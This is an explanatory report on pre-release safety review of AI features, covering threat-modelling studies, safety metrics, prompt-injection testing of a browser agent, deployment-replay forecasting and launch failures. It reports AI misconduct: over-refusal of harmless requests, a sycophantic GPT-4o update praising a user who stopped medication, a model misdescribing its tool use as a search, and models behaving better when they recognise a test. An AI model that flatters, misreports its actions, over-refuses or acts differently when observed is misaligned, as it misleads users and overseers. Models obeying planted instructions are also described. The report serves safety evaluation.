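A tool can also get high ratings because of who volunteers to rate it. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026), 30 design professionals watched two videos about a toolkit of cards and other materials for thinking about harm. They gave it uniformly high ratings, which the paper links to its choice of experienced designers who already worked with AI. Ratings based on videos are very weak evidence that the toolkit would help designers find a harm.

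Newer tools also try to make better use of past incidents. Farsight's users rated its news reports lower than its other features, partly because some reports had little to do with their application. *RiskLens* (2026) instead ranks past incidents using explicit facts about the new product, such as how it works and who uses it. In the workshops that Govers and colleagues ran, related incidents, such as real cases of romance fraud involving relationship chatbots, helped make the discussion concrete.

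### STRIDE, attack trees and misuse cases

Experiments on the older methods are often better at measuring what people miss, because security researchers have long lists of known threats to check against. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) had 57 final-year master's students apply STRIDE to a system for publishing newspapers online. The students, drawn from three successive years of a university course, worked in teams and could consult a catalogue of threats.

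In the first two years, two security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system and compared them with each team's report. On average, a team listed 21 correct threats and 5 wrong ones, and missed 39. Over all three years, 19% to 24% of the threats teams listed were wrong, and teams missed 64% to 69% of the threats that applied. Many of the wrong threats were unrealistic or too vague to assess.

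Results varied widely between teams. The best team found 53 threats and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. Teams that worked longer didn't find more correct threats, but teams that considered the search more difficult did, perhaps because they had a better idea of how much there was to find. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that most students didn't realise how much they had missed.

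The email team could also miss many threats in a single session without noticing, because a list of 26 threats can look thorough even if 39 more are missing. In the two categories with the most missed threats, the experts saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting, which suggests that separate teams would find some of the threats the others missed. If each team finds 36% of the threats and misses the rest purely by chance, two teams working separately would find about 59% between them. The real gain would probably be smaller because some threats are harder for everyone to spot.

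In the study, a threat counted as correct only if it matched something in the catalogue. The scores therefore show how well students used a checklist and don't measure a team's ability to think of an entirely new kind of attack, as prompt injection once was.

The analysis may also have improved the design. In the third year, the teams wrote requirements for login and access rights both before and after using STRIDE. They neglected the login requirements at first, even though their instructions asked for them, but after using STRIDE they required passwords that are hard to guess and sessions that expire. No other group made a second attempt without STRIDE, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again.

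Later research compared two versions of STRIDE, one that examines each part of a system and one that examines each interaction between parts. It found no significant difference in how quickly teams found threats or in how many of their threats were correct, according to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024).

Opdahl and Sindre, who invented misuse cases, compared them with attack trees in 2009. An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal, such as reading someone's mail, and branches into the different ways to achieve it. According to a summary by Scandariato and colleagues, the experiment involved 63 students, and its results suggested that attack trees help people find more threats. The result is more believable because it went against the researchers' own method. But they didn't check whether the threats were correct or relevant, so some of the extra ones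 may have been worthless.

*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* describes a similar experiment with practitioners in their own workplaces, who also tended to find more threats with attack trees. With misuse cases, they tended to find threats from earlier stages of development, which helps a team that has only a design document. The email team could reasonably use both methods, starting with misuse cases and then drawing an attack tree for the worst of them.

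This agreement between students and practitioners is reassuring because so many of the experiments used students. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* tested a different method, which uses a diagram to link an unwanted event to its causes and consequences. Graduate students with little experience did about as well as security experts on a familiar, well-defined case. Experience may matter more for a new AI feature, which is seldom familiar or well defined.

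Deciding which threats are real is a harder problem for all these experiments, because a panel of experts can overlook the same threats as the participants. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem by analysing software deliberately built with known security holes and counting how many of them the analysis covers. It uses two such applications, one of them an imitation bank, to compare an AI-assisted method with an existing tool. A company could test its reviewers in the same way by planting a few flaws in the design of an AI feature and seeing which ones they find.

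### What practitioners say about the work

Experiments remove most of the pressures of a real job. Participants are paid and have time set aside for the task, and no launch depends on what they find. Interviews, which several of the experiments on AI tools included, give a better idea of what happens at work.

Many people who build AI features don't think about harm unless something prompts them. Before testing Farsight, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten people at Google about how they wrote prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms at that stage, but none of the other six said so. Some participants in the main experiment said they had never tried to foresee harms before, and one said developers have little incentive to do so.

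Imagining misuse can also be unpleasant. In an early round of interviews for Privy, one practitioner said they "don't really like assuming our user doing something pretty bad". A participant in the Farsight study said that people in general don't like thinking about bad things. This may be one reason to give the job to a red team.

Lee and colleagues also asked their 24 participants about obstacles at work. One expected their boss to say that privacy was "not our first priority" unless someone raised a concern. Another said that if the privacy specialists don't report a problem, the product team isn't responsible for it. Each group can then assume that the other is looking for risks, and a hazard that either could have found may go unnoticed.

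Developers may also be afraid to report risks. One participant said developers' risk reports would never reach the company's leaders, because a developer "wouldn't want to get in trouble" for having missed something. Another said they could point out a privacy risk, but the leaders would decide whether to fix it or release the feature anyway. Brainstorming tools can't solve either problem, but a company could help by rewarding people who report risks in their own work and by requiring leaders to record why they accepted a risk.

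In the workshops that Govers and colleagues ran, participants disagreed about how to divide the work between people and AI. Teams liked having the AI sort their notes but often wanted to come up with their own ideas first. Some used it mainly when they were stuck or short of time. One participant noticed that under time pressure, the team became "less critical of what the tool said". Product reviews are often rushed too, so teams may rely on the AI most when they are least likely to check its suggestions.

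These interviews show what can go wrong in a review but not how often, because ten people from one company, or 24 from the researchers' own professional networks, can't represent the whole industry. But the interviewees' complaints fit Zvika Krieger's criticism of self-assessments at Meta. The complaints are also more specific than anything the experiments could reveal, since counting the harms people listed wouldn't show that someone was afraid to pass the list on.

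### Whether early review prevents incidents

None of these studies followed a product after release to find out whether early review led to fewer incidents. The experiments used imaginary products, student exercises or short tasks, and they measured how many harms people listed or how good raters thought the lists were. A team could do well on both measures and still miss a harm that later occurs, or foresee it but fail to prevent it because a manager decides to release the feature anyway.

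*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* describes earlier research in which practitioners agreed that analysing threats makes a product more secure. Govers and colleagues write that early brainstorming about AI's effects can reduce harmful incidents, but the work they cite for this is a list of types of risk. These beliefs are reasonable, because a team can't deliberately guard against a harm that nobody has thought of. But a company can't infer from this how many incidents a review would prevent, or whether another week of brainstorming would prevent more than another week of testing.

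Comparing reviewed features with unreviewed ones wouldn't answer the question either, because companies review their riskiest features most closely, and those might have more incidents even if the reviews work well. A fair test would assign similar features at random to an ordinary or a more thorough review.

Such a test would have to be large because serious incidents are rare. Suppose 2% of features cause a serious incident within a year and thorough review halves this rate. A company would need about 2,300 features in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even Microsoft, with nearly 2,500 generative AI cases a year, would need almost two years to fill both groups. A company would get an answer sooner if it also counted near misses and user complaints.

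A cheaper test would use old features whose problems are already known. Researchers would give teams the original design documents, have them use different methods, and count how many of the actual incidents each team predicted. The cases would have to be new to the participants and to any AI tool helping them. Companies have suitable cases in their own files, including problems they fixed before the public heard about them. Meta could use this kind of test to check its automated reviews.

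## Combining safety metrics with performance metrics

After a team foresees a harm, it has to measure how often its feature causes that harm and decide how much of it to accept in exchange for a more useful product. The email team could remove all risk by never releasing the assistant, or please impatient users by dropping the approval step. Most choices lie between these extremes, so the team needs to measure both safety and usefulness.

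| Measure | What it counts | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Tested inputs on which the feature breaks a behaviour limit | It reveals private details in 4 of 1,000 test conversations (0.4%) |
| Attack success rate | Deliberate attacks that achieve the attacker's aim | It obeys 3 of 1,500 planted instructions (0.2%) |
| Over-refusal rate | Allowed requests that the feature refuses or blocks | It declines 20 of 1,000 ordinary requests (2%) |
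| Severity-weighted harm | Violations, each multiplied by a weight for how bad it is | 10 points per 10,000 conversations |
| Task success rate | Tasks the feature completes correctly | It writes the right reply to the right person 870 times in 1,000 (87%) |

Severity weights matter when two versions break the rules equally often. Suppose the team gives one point for pasting a colleague's mobile number into a message to a supplier, and 1,000 points for telling someone a former partner's current home address. Two versions of the assistant each commit ten violations in 10,000 conversations. The first reveals ten mobile numbers and scores 10 points. The second reveals nine mobile numbers and one home address and scores 1,009. Unlike the 1-to-10 ratings in an FMEA, these weights have to express a ratio, because the team is claiming that revealing one home address is as bad as revealing 1,000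 mobile numbers.

Readers can also easily misread a percentage by forgetting what it is a percentage of. An attack success rate of 0.2% means that the assistant obeys one planted instruction in 500. It doesn't mean that one email in 500 causes harm, since most emails contain no attack.

### A limit, a score or a margin

Suppose the email team has built three versions of the assistant and knows how each one performs.

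| Version | Users who like it | Planted instructions it obeys | Weighted score | Within a 0.1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 0.1% | 76.0 | Yes |
| Chatty | 74% | 5% | 78.2 | No |
| Cautious | 60% | 0.02% | 68.0 | Yes |

With a release gate, the team rejects every version whose harm rate is above a limit, τ, and picks the most useful of the rest:

maximise usefulness, subject to harm rate ≤ τ

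If τ is 0.1%, the team rejects the chatty version and releases the plain one. The limit can apply to a test result, as here, or to expected harm per year, as in the uplift model. The AI Security Institute argues that thresholds on safeguard measurements make transparent release decisions possible.

The weighted score in the table is 0.8 times the percentage of users who like a version, plus 0.2 times the percentage of planted instructions it ignores. The chatty version scores higher because its four-point gain in popularity outweighs a fiftyfold rise in successful attacks. If the assistant's users receive 100 planted instructions a day, the plain version follows one every ten days and the chatty version follows five a day.

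Equal weights don't solve the problem. The plain version would then win by 84.95 to 84.5, but one more point of popularity would put the chatty version ahead again. This is because almost any version ignores at least 95% of attacks, so the safety part of the score hardly varies, while popularity can vary by 10 or 20 points. Popularity can also be a poor guide to quality. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that users had liked in tests because it flattered them too much.

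OpenAI's formula for training safe completions multiplies helpfulness by safety, so a high helpfulness score can't make up for a safety score of zero in the same answer. But a few zeros can still go unnoticed in an average over thousands of answers.

A gate set at 0.1% would reject a very useful version at 0.11% and would treat versions at 0.1% and 0.02% as equally acceptable. Gates make sense for severe harms, with a weighted score to choose among the versions that pass, whose remaining differences are in things like tone and speed.

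The third method, a guardrail metric, suits changes to a product that already has users. Suppose the team is considering a shorter approval screen. It runs an A/B test to see whether people deal with their mail faster, and it also counts how many users report a message that went to the wrong person. Currently, 1% of users report this each month, and the team decides before the test that the new screen may raise that figure by at most 0.1 percentage points.

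With 5,000 users in each group, 50 report a misdirected message with the old screen and 60 with the new one. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the test hasn't shown that the new screen is acceptable, because the true increase could be as large as about 0.5 percentage points, five times the margin of 0.1. To show that the new screen is acceptable, the upper end of the plausible range has to be below the margin. If the two screens were equally safe, the team would need about 120,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of meeting that requirement.

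Margins also add up. If a team makes ten changes and each raises the rate of misdirected messages by the permitted 0.1 points, the rate will have doubled without any change failing a test. The team can prevent this by comparing every new version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version.

### What a filter blocks

Many AI features use a filter that blocks harmful requests. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Each day the filter would block 950 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

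| Requests per day | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,995 | 9,949,005 | 9,999,000 |

The filter misses about 50 harmful requests every day and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. Although it blocks only a small share of harmless requests, fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful, because there are 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one.

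If the company suspended the account after every block, nearly all the people it suspended would be innocent. Checking the blocked requests by hand, at one minute each, would take about 850 hours a day, or more than 100 full-time reviewers. It would be more practical to run a slower but more accurate automatic check on only the requests that the first filter flags.

The company could also make the filter stricter. If a new setting catches 99% of harmful requests but blocks 2% of harmless ones, 10 harmful requests a day get through instead of 50, while the number of harmless requests blocked rises to about 200,000. The stricter setting blocks 3,750 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. This tradeoff would be bad for a filter that blocks insults, but it could be right for one that blocks material that sexually exploits children.

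### Microsoft's image generators

Microsoft launched the image generator MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025. The team first tested the model without filters, which gave them a baseline for judging the filters. The unfiltered model could produce a limited range of harmful pictures, especially when testers were trying to get them.

The team then turned on filters for text prompts and generated images, and ran its own adversarial prompts. Some questionable images got through, so the team added more detectors and tested the result on a public benchmark. By then, the remaining cases were highly ambiguous.

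The last step was a separate review of child safety. The model sometimes drew children without being explicitly asked to, for example in a picture of people jumping on a trampoline. The more sensitive filter setting was meant to make this rarer. Microsoft doesn't say how many harmless pictures this setting blocks, so outsiders can't compare that number with the number of worrying pictures it stops.

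MAI-Image-2, launched in spring 2026, used the same basic safeguards. This time, people also reviewed more than 2,000 generated pictures. They marked a very small number as potentially harmful, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy, but none was clearly unsafe. The filters blocked all sexualised content involving children. Microsoft rated the risk as low, partly because the doubtful pictures were sporadic and followed no pattern.

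The absence of a pattern suggests that no particular kind of request reliably gets past the filters, but random failures will still occur regularly in a product that generates enough images.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Microsoft gave no over-refusal rate for its image generators, but researchers have measured over-refusal in several recent chat models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the older tests have become too easy. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of questions on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and harder set. A company could therefore report a refusal rate of 1% or 30%, depending on which test it chose.

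Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. A simple method is to search each answer for opening phrases typical of a refusal. GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal and then answered anyway, so this method gave it a refusal rate of 32.8% on the requests in the study, compared with 20.9% when a judge assessed the answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 declined in a more conversational way, so the phrase search gave a rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judge. The phrase search alone would have greatly exaggerated the difference between the two models.

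Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, can come from a filter in front of the model as well as from the model itself. On OR-Bench-Hard, a hard set of harmless requests, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%, so the filter caused nearly three-quarters of the over-refusal. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. That can be true alongside the OR-Bench-Hard result, because the two findings come from different tests and a model can be more permissive than its filter. Users get no answer whether the filter or the model refuses, so a product team should measure the two together. It should also measure them separately, because retraining the model won't fix a filter that is too strict.

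Over-refusal can be much worse in a specialised field. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research requests, including 12 harmless ones that were each sent five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the harmless requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. The sample was small, and the paper's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.7, 81.9% to 96.4%, treats the 60 answers as independent. If the model always gave the same response to the same request, the effective sample would be 12 and the interval would run from about 65% to 99%, though even a 65% refusal rate would make the model nearly useless to a biologist.

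Some models also refused far more often under some framings of the requests than others. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the full set, which included harmful requests, under the original framing and 86.7% under another.

Companies can reduce over-refusal after release. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that it has updated the biology safeguards on a later model, Claude Fable 5, in a way that "substantially reduces false positives".

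Safety and over-refusal often rise together, so a team that reports only one of the two rates can make a model look better than it is. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones. Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says that the safety instructions it adds on its own website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

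### How many trials are enough

Many safety tests end without a single failure, and the team has to decide what that proves. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

2,000 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 0.15%. Microsoft reviewed roughly that many MAI-Image-2 pictures. If those pictures were a fair sample of what users would make, a service that produced a million pictures a day could still produce up to 1,500 clearly unsafe ones a day. The review was worth doing, though, because it would very probably have revealed a failure rate of 1%.

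A team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,750 trials, and if two fail, it needs about 6,300. The team should choose the number of trials and the number of permitted failures in advance, because a team that keeps adding trials until the result looks acceptable will eventually pass a feature that should have failed.

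A strict test can also reject a good product. If the assistant's true failure rate is one in 3,000, a third of the limit, it would still fail at least once in 3,000 trials 63% of the time. The team can avoid many of these false rejections by running a longer test that permits a few failures.

A/B tests have the same difficulty with rare harms. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 50,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no cases. If only the new version causes the harm, and half of the conversations use that version, the chance of seeing no cases rises to 78%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case would require about 300,000 conversations with the new version, which would harm three people on average.

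### Attackers who keep trying

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what will happen after release. These assumptions are reasonable for accidents, because one user making a typing error that confuses the assistant doesn't make the next user more likely to do the same. But an attacker can keep changing a message until it works, then send it to a million people.

The tests are rarely independent either. A team that rewords one attack 2,000 times learns a lot about that attack but very little about others. The effective sample size is somewhere between one and 2,000, so the 0.15% limit no longer applies.

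Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show how much an attacker's persistence matters, according to figures reported by the technology news site VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

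If each attempt on the screen had been independent, with a 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded 95% of the time after only 15 attempts and almost always by the 200th. The measured figure is lower, presumably because some situations were hard to attack and others were easy. So a team can't calculate the risk from a persistent attacker using the success rate of a single attempt. It has to run the repeated attempts and report how many it allowed.

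### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic has published attack success rates at each stage of the release of its browser agent, Claude in Chrome (first called Claude for Chrome). The agent reads web pages, clicks and types for the user, which exposes it to prompt injection.

| Date | Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases covering 29 scenarios | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
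| November 2025 | Attacker that adapts, with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (safeguards from November 2025) |
| 2026 | The same stronger attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026 | The same stronger attacks | Fable 5 | – | 0.3% |

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports the first test. The agent acted without the user's confirmation for most steps, so the rates don't include the benefit of a person watching. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, new safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic then let 1,000 subscribers try the agent, but blocked it from some risky kinds of website, such as financial services.

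Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate", which seems fair for an agent with access to someone's email. If users of the email assistant received 100 planted instructions a day, about 11 would succeed. But the pilot was small, and Anthropic told its users to avoid sites with financial, medical or other sensitive information, so few people were at risk.

By November, the rate for the newest model had fallen to 1.4%, and Anthropic opened the agent to everyone on its Max subscription plan. The company acknowledged that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

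Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the 2026 tests. Every attack in the older test now failed against the newest models, even without the additional safeguards, so Anthropic replaced the test with a harder one. With the latest safeguards, the new attacks failed every time against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5. A few succeeded against Fable 5, all in situations where Anthropic judged the possible damage minor. The agent is now available on every paid plan.

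Opus 4.5 with the November 2025 safeguards had a rate of 1.4% in the first test and 16.7% in the second, about twelve times as high. Anthropic also changed the model's settings and how it graded attacks, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, a team that had released the agent because 1.4% was below its limit would have been relying on the weakness of its own attackers. A team has to specify the test along with the threshold, and review the threshold when the test changes.

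Results of zero need careful interpretation for the same reason. According to the news site The Decoder, Opus 5 withstood attacks in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, this rules out only attack success rates above about 2.3%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. That drop on the same test shows real progress, but the browser result applies only to the particular attacks used there.

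Anthropic also changed how the agent gets permission. By default, a classifier now compares each action with the user's request and approves those it classifies as safe, though users can go back to approving actions themselves. This prevents people from clicking "yes" without reading, but it relies on an AI system's judgement, whereas the email assistant has a restriction enforced by ordinary code. The attack success rate therefore matters more than it did during the pilot, because fewer users will be checking actions and able to catch the attacks that succeed.

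The announcements don't give a rate that the agent had to reach before each expansion. In August 2025, Anthropic said only that it wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. It was sensible to have fewer users when the rate was high and add more as it fell, but outsiders can't tell what result would have delayed the next expansion.

### One threshold for the email assistant

The email team can do better by writing its limit down before the test:

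> The assistant may obey at most one in 1,000 planted instructions, at 95% confidence, when professional testers attack the complete product with methods its engineers have not seen.

"Obey" includes preparing a harmful message that the user then declines to send, because the team measures the approval step separately.

The team sets the limit by estimating the harm that would remain. Suppose the assistant reads a million emails a day and one in 10,000 contains planted instructions, which makes 100 attacks a day. At the limit, the assistant obeys one every ten days. If users catch nine in ten bad drafts at the approval screen, about three or four harmful messages go out each year. The team has to decide whether it can defend that figure to the people whose files would leak. If not, it can lower the limit, or restrict which files the assistant may attach so that each leak does less damage.

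Without the approval step, the assistant would need a limit of one in 10,000 to keep the harm the same, and a test with no failures would need about 30,000 trials instead of 3,000 to show that it met the limit.

The limit applies to each attack, so an attacker can raise the chance of success by trying repeatedly. At one in 1,000, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who learns from failure will do better. The team should also report the success rate after many attempts, and the assistant should stop processing a sender's mail once it detects an attack. An attacker can open new accounts, but that takes time.

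The limit is demanding but not absurd compared with Anthropic's figures. The browser agent's 1.4% in November 2025 was 14 times the limit, and Fable 5's 0.3% in the newest test is three times the limit. Opus 5's zero would show that it meets the limit only if the test contained about 3,000 sufficiently different attacks. Most attacks that reach ordinary users are probably weaker than those of professional testers, so the true rate for those users should be lower than the measured one, at least until someone publishes an attack method that works.

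Among the versions that meet this limit, the team should release the one that completes the most tasks.

### Replaying real conversations

The estimate of three or four harmful messages a year rests on guesses about what people will ask the assistant to do after release. Ordinary safety tests can't supply those figures, because testers deliberately choose difficult inputs. A company with an earlier version of the product can get better figures from what people have already asked that version to do.

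*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses recent ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers take a sample of these conversations, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content that breaks the rules or lies about using a tool, and a separate search looks for new kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

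The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, but they had improved the method after the model's release. Their forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a problem's true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 7 in 100,000. This is accurate enough to distinguish a problem that affects one reply in 1,000 from one that affects one in 100,000.

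The replay was particularly good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. The researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the rate of a problem changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The replay got the direction right in 12 of them and the usual test in 7, which is about as good as chance. A team that relied on difficult prompts alone could easily have believed that a growing problem was shrinking.

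For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was no more accurate overall than simply assuming that every rate of misbehaviour would stay the same as for the previous model. Replaying was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It did better on rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where it was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Safety reviewers most need to know about these large changes, so the method is still useful, but 11 cases are too few to say how useful.

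The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation. Despite the inaccurate forecast, the replay would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, even though nobody had been looking for it.

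Replayed conversations are also harder for models to recognize as tests than artificial ones. Models can often tell when someone is testing them, and may then behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test, it said yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test.

The email assistant would be harder to simulate than a chatbot because it acts on an inbox that keeps changing, and the team can't let an unreleased version send real mail. Williams and colleagues handled a similar problem with coding agents by using another AI model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions chose the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, and records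 of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The email team could build a simulated mail service in the same way, using past delivery reports and error messages.

OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't get real conversations, which are private. When its researchers used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Public data could still help a start-up with no users of its own. Privacy is a more delicate problem for an email company, because its records contain messages from people who never agreed to this use of them. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers and conversations with attached files, both of which an office email assistant depends on.

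Replaying old conversations can't show what would happen when people use a new function. If the existing product can only write drafts, for example, nobody has yet asked it to answer their mail unsupervised for a week. Old conversations also contain few attacks designed for a tool that didn't exist at the time. The team could first release the new function to a small group, with approval required for every message, and replay those sessions when it considers relaxing the approval requirement.

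OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore continues to use red teaming and targeted tests for the worst cases, because testers can create the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it to occur.

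## What happened after launch

A feature can pass its tests because it is safe, or because nobody tested for the problem it has. Companies often find out which only after the public starts using the feature. Records of these launches are uneven, because companies explain their mistakes mainly when they have to and rarely say who approved what.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot flatter users. Most of the evidence about the pre-release review comes from the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

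OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them just to please them. Its Model Spec prohibited this, and its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process didn't yet use their work. Unlike Meta, whose rules for chats with children were themselves bad, OpenAI had a good rule against sycophancy but no test for it.

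The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A team that tests each change separately can easily miss this kind of effect.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before the launch:

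- Offline evaluations measured skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which they called "vibe checks".
- A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. The results were good, except that some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

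The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update. It counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the training had just taught the model to earn them, so a more flattering model ought to do well on the test. The test was also small, so it was unlikely to catch rare harms.

OpenAI launched the update because its users approved of it, despite its testers' unease. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, asks who authorised the release and what result the update needed to pass. OpenAI answers neither question in its account, saying only that "we" made the decision.

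The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

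A Georgetown Law brief reports that one user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and that ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. The brief also describes people whose long conversations with ChatGPT fed serious delusions, including a man who died after charging at police officers with a knife. These cases show why sycophancy is a safety problem, but not that this update caused them.

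OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small changes. Most importantly, it promised to treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative, such as testers' concerns, and the A/B test looked good.

Testers sometimes feel uneasy about a good update, so a company that stopped for every hunch would release very little. It could instead require the team to turn the unease into a test before launching. A few hundred conversations in which users describe bad plans would have taken perhaps a few days to write and run, and would probably have exposed the flattery.

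OpenAI added the missing test, and its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a public report on the model's safety tests, included sycophancy scores. Shortly before that, Georgetown Law complained that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no independent check of them. Evidence that a tester's doubts have stopped a launch despite good numbers is harder to find. The closest public example is a model that OpenAI held back in September 2026, but its numbers were also bad.

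### Grok's image editing on X

In late 2025, users of the social network X could ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs. Many asked it to undress real people, including children, and the resulting images appeared on X.

This misuse was easy to foresee. Apps that "nudify" photographs had existed for years, and xAI had already given its video generator a "spicy" setting for sexual content. A team could have written the misuse case in an afternoon from a one-page description of the feature, which let anyone edit a stranger's photo and let everyone see the result.

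There is little sign that X did this work. Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in X's three annual risk reports, and found that their discussion of child safety dealt mostly with checking users' ages and controlling children's access to the platform. Those measures do not protect a child whose photograph an adult has uploaded. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a low risk, on the grounds that X's controls were managing it.

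Nobody outside the companies knows who approved the editing feature. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She believes the companies removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate the value of X. The evidence of neglect is stronger than that of intent, since a tiny team and a missing assessment would explain what happened.

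The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based the estimate on a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period. Vergnolle reports the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which makes it sound more certain than it is. The estimate implies that the sample contained about 100 sexualised images of children, so sampling error alone could make the true number a fifth higher or lower. Some of the images might also not meet every country's legal definition of abuse material. Even the lower figure, about 18,000, would be more than 1,600 a day.

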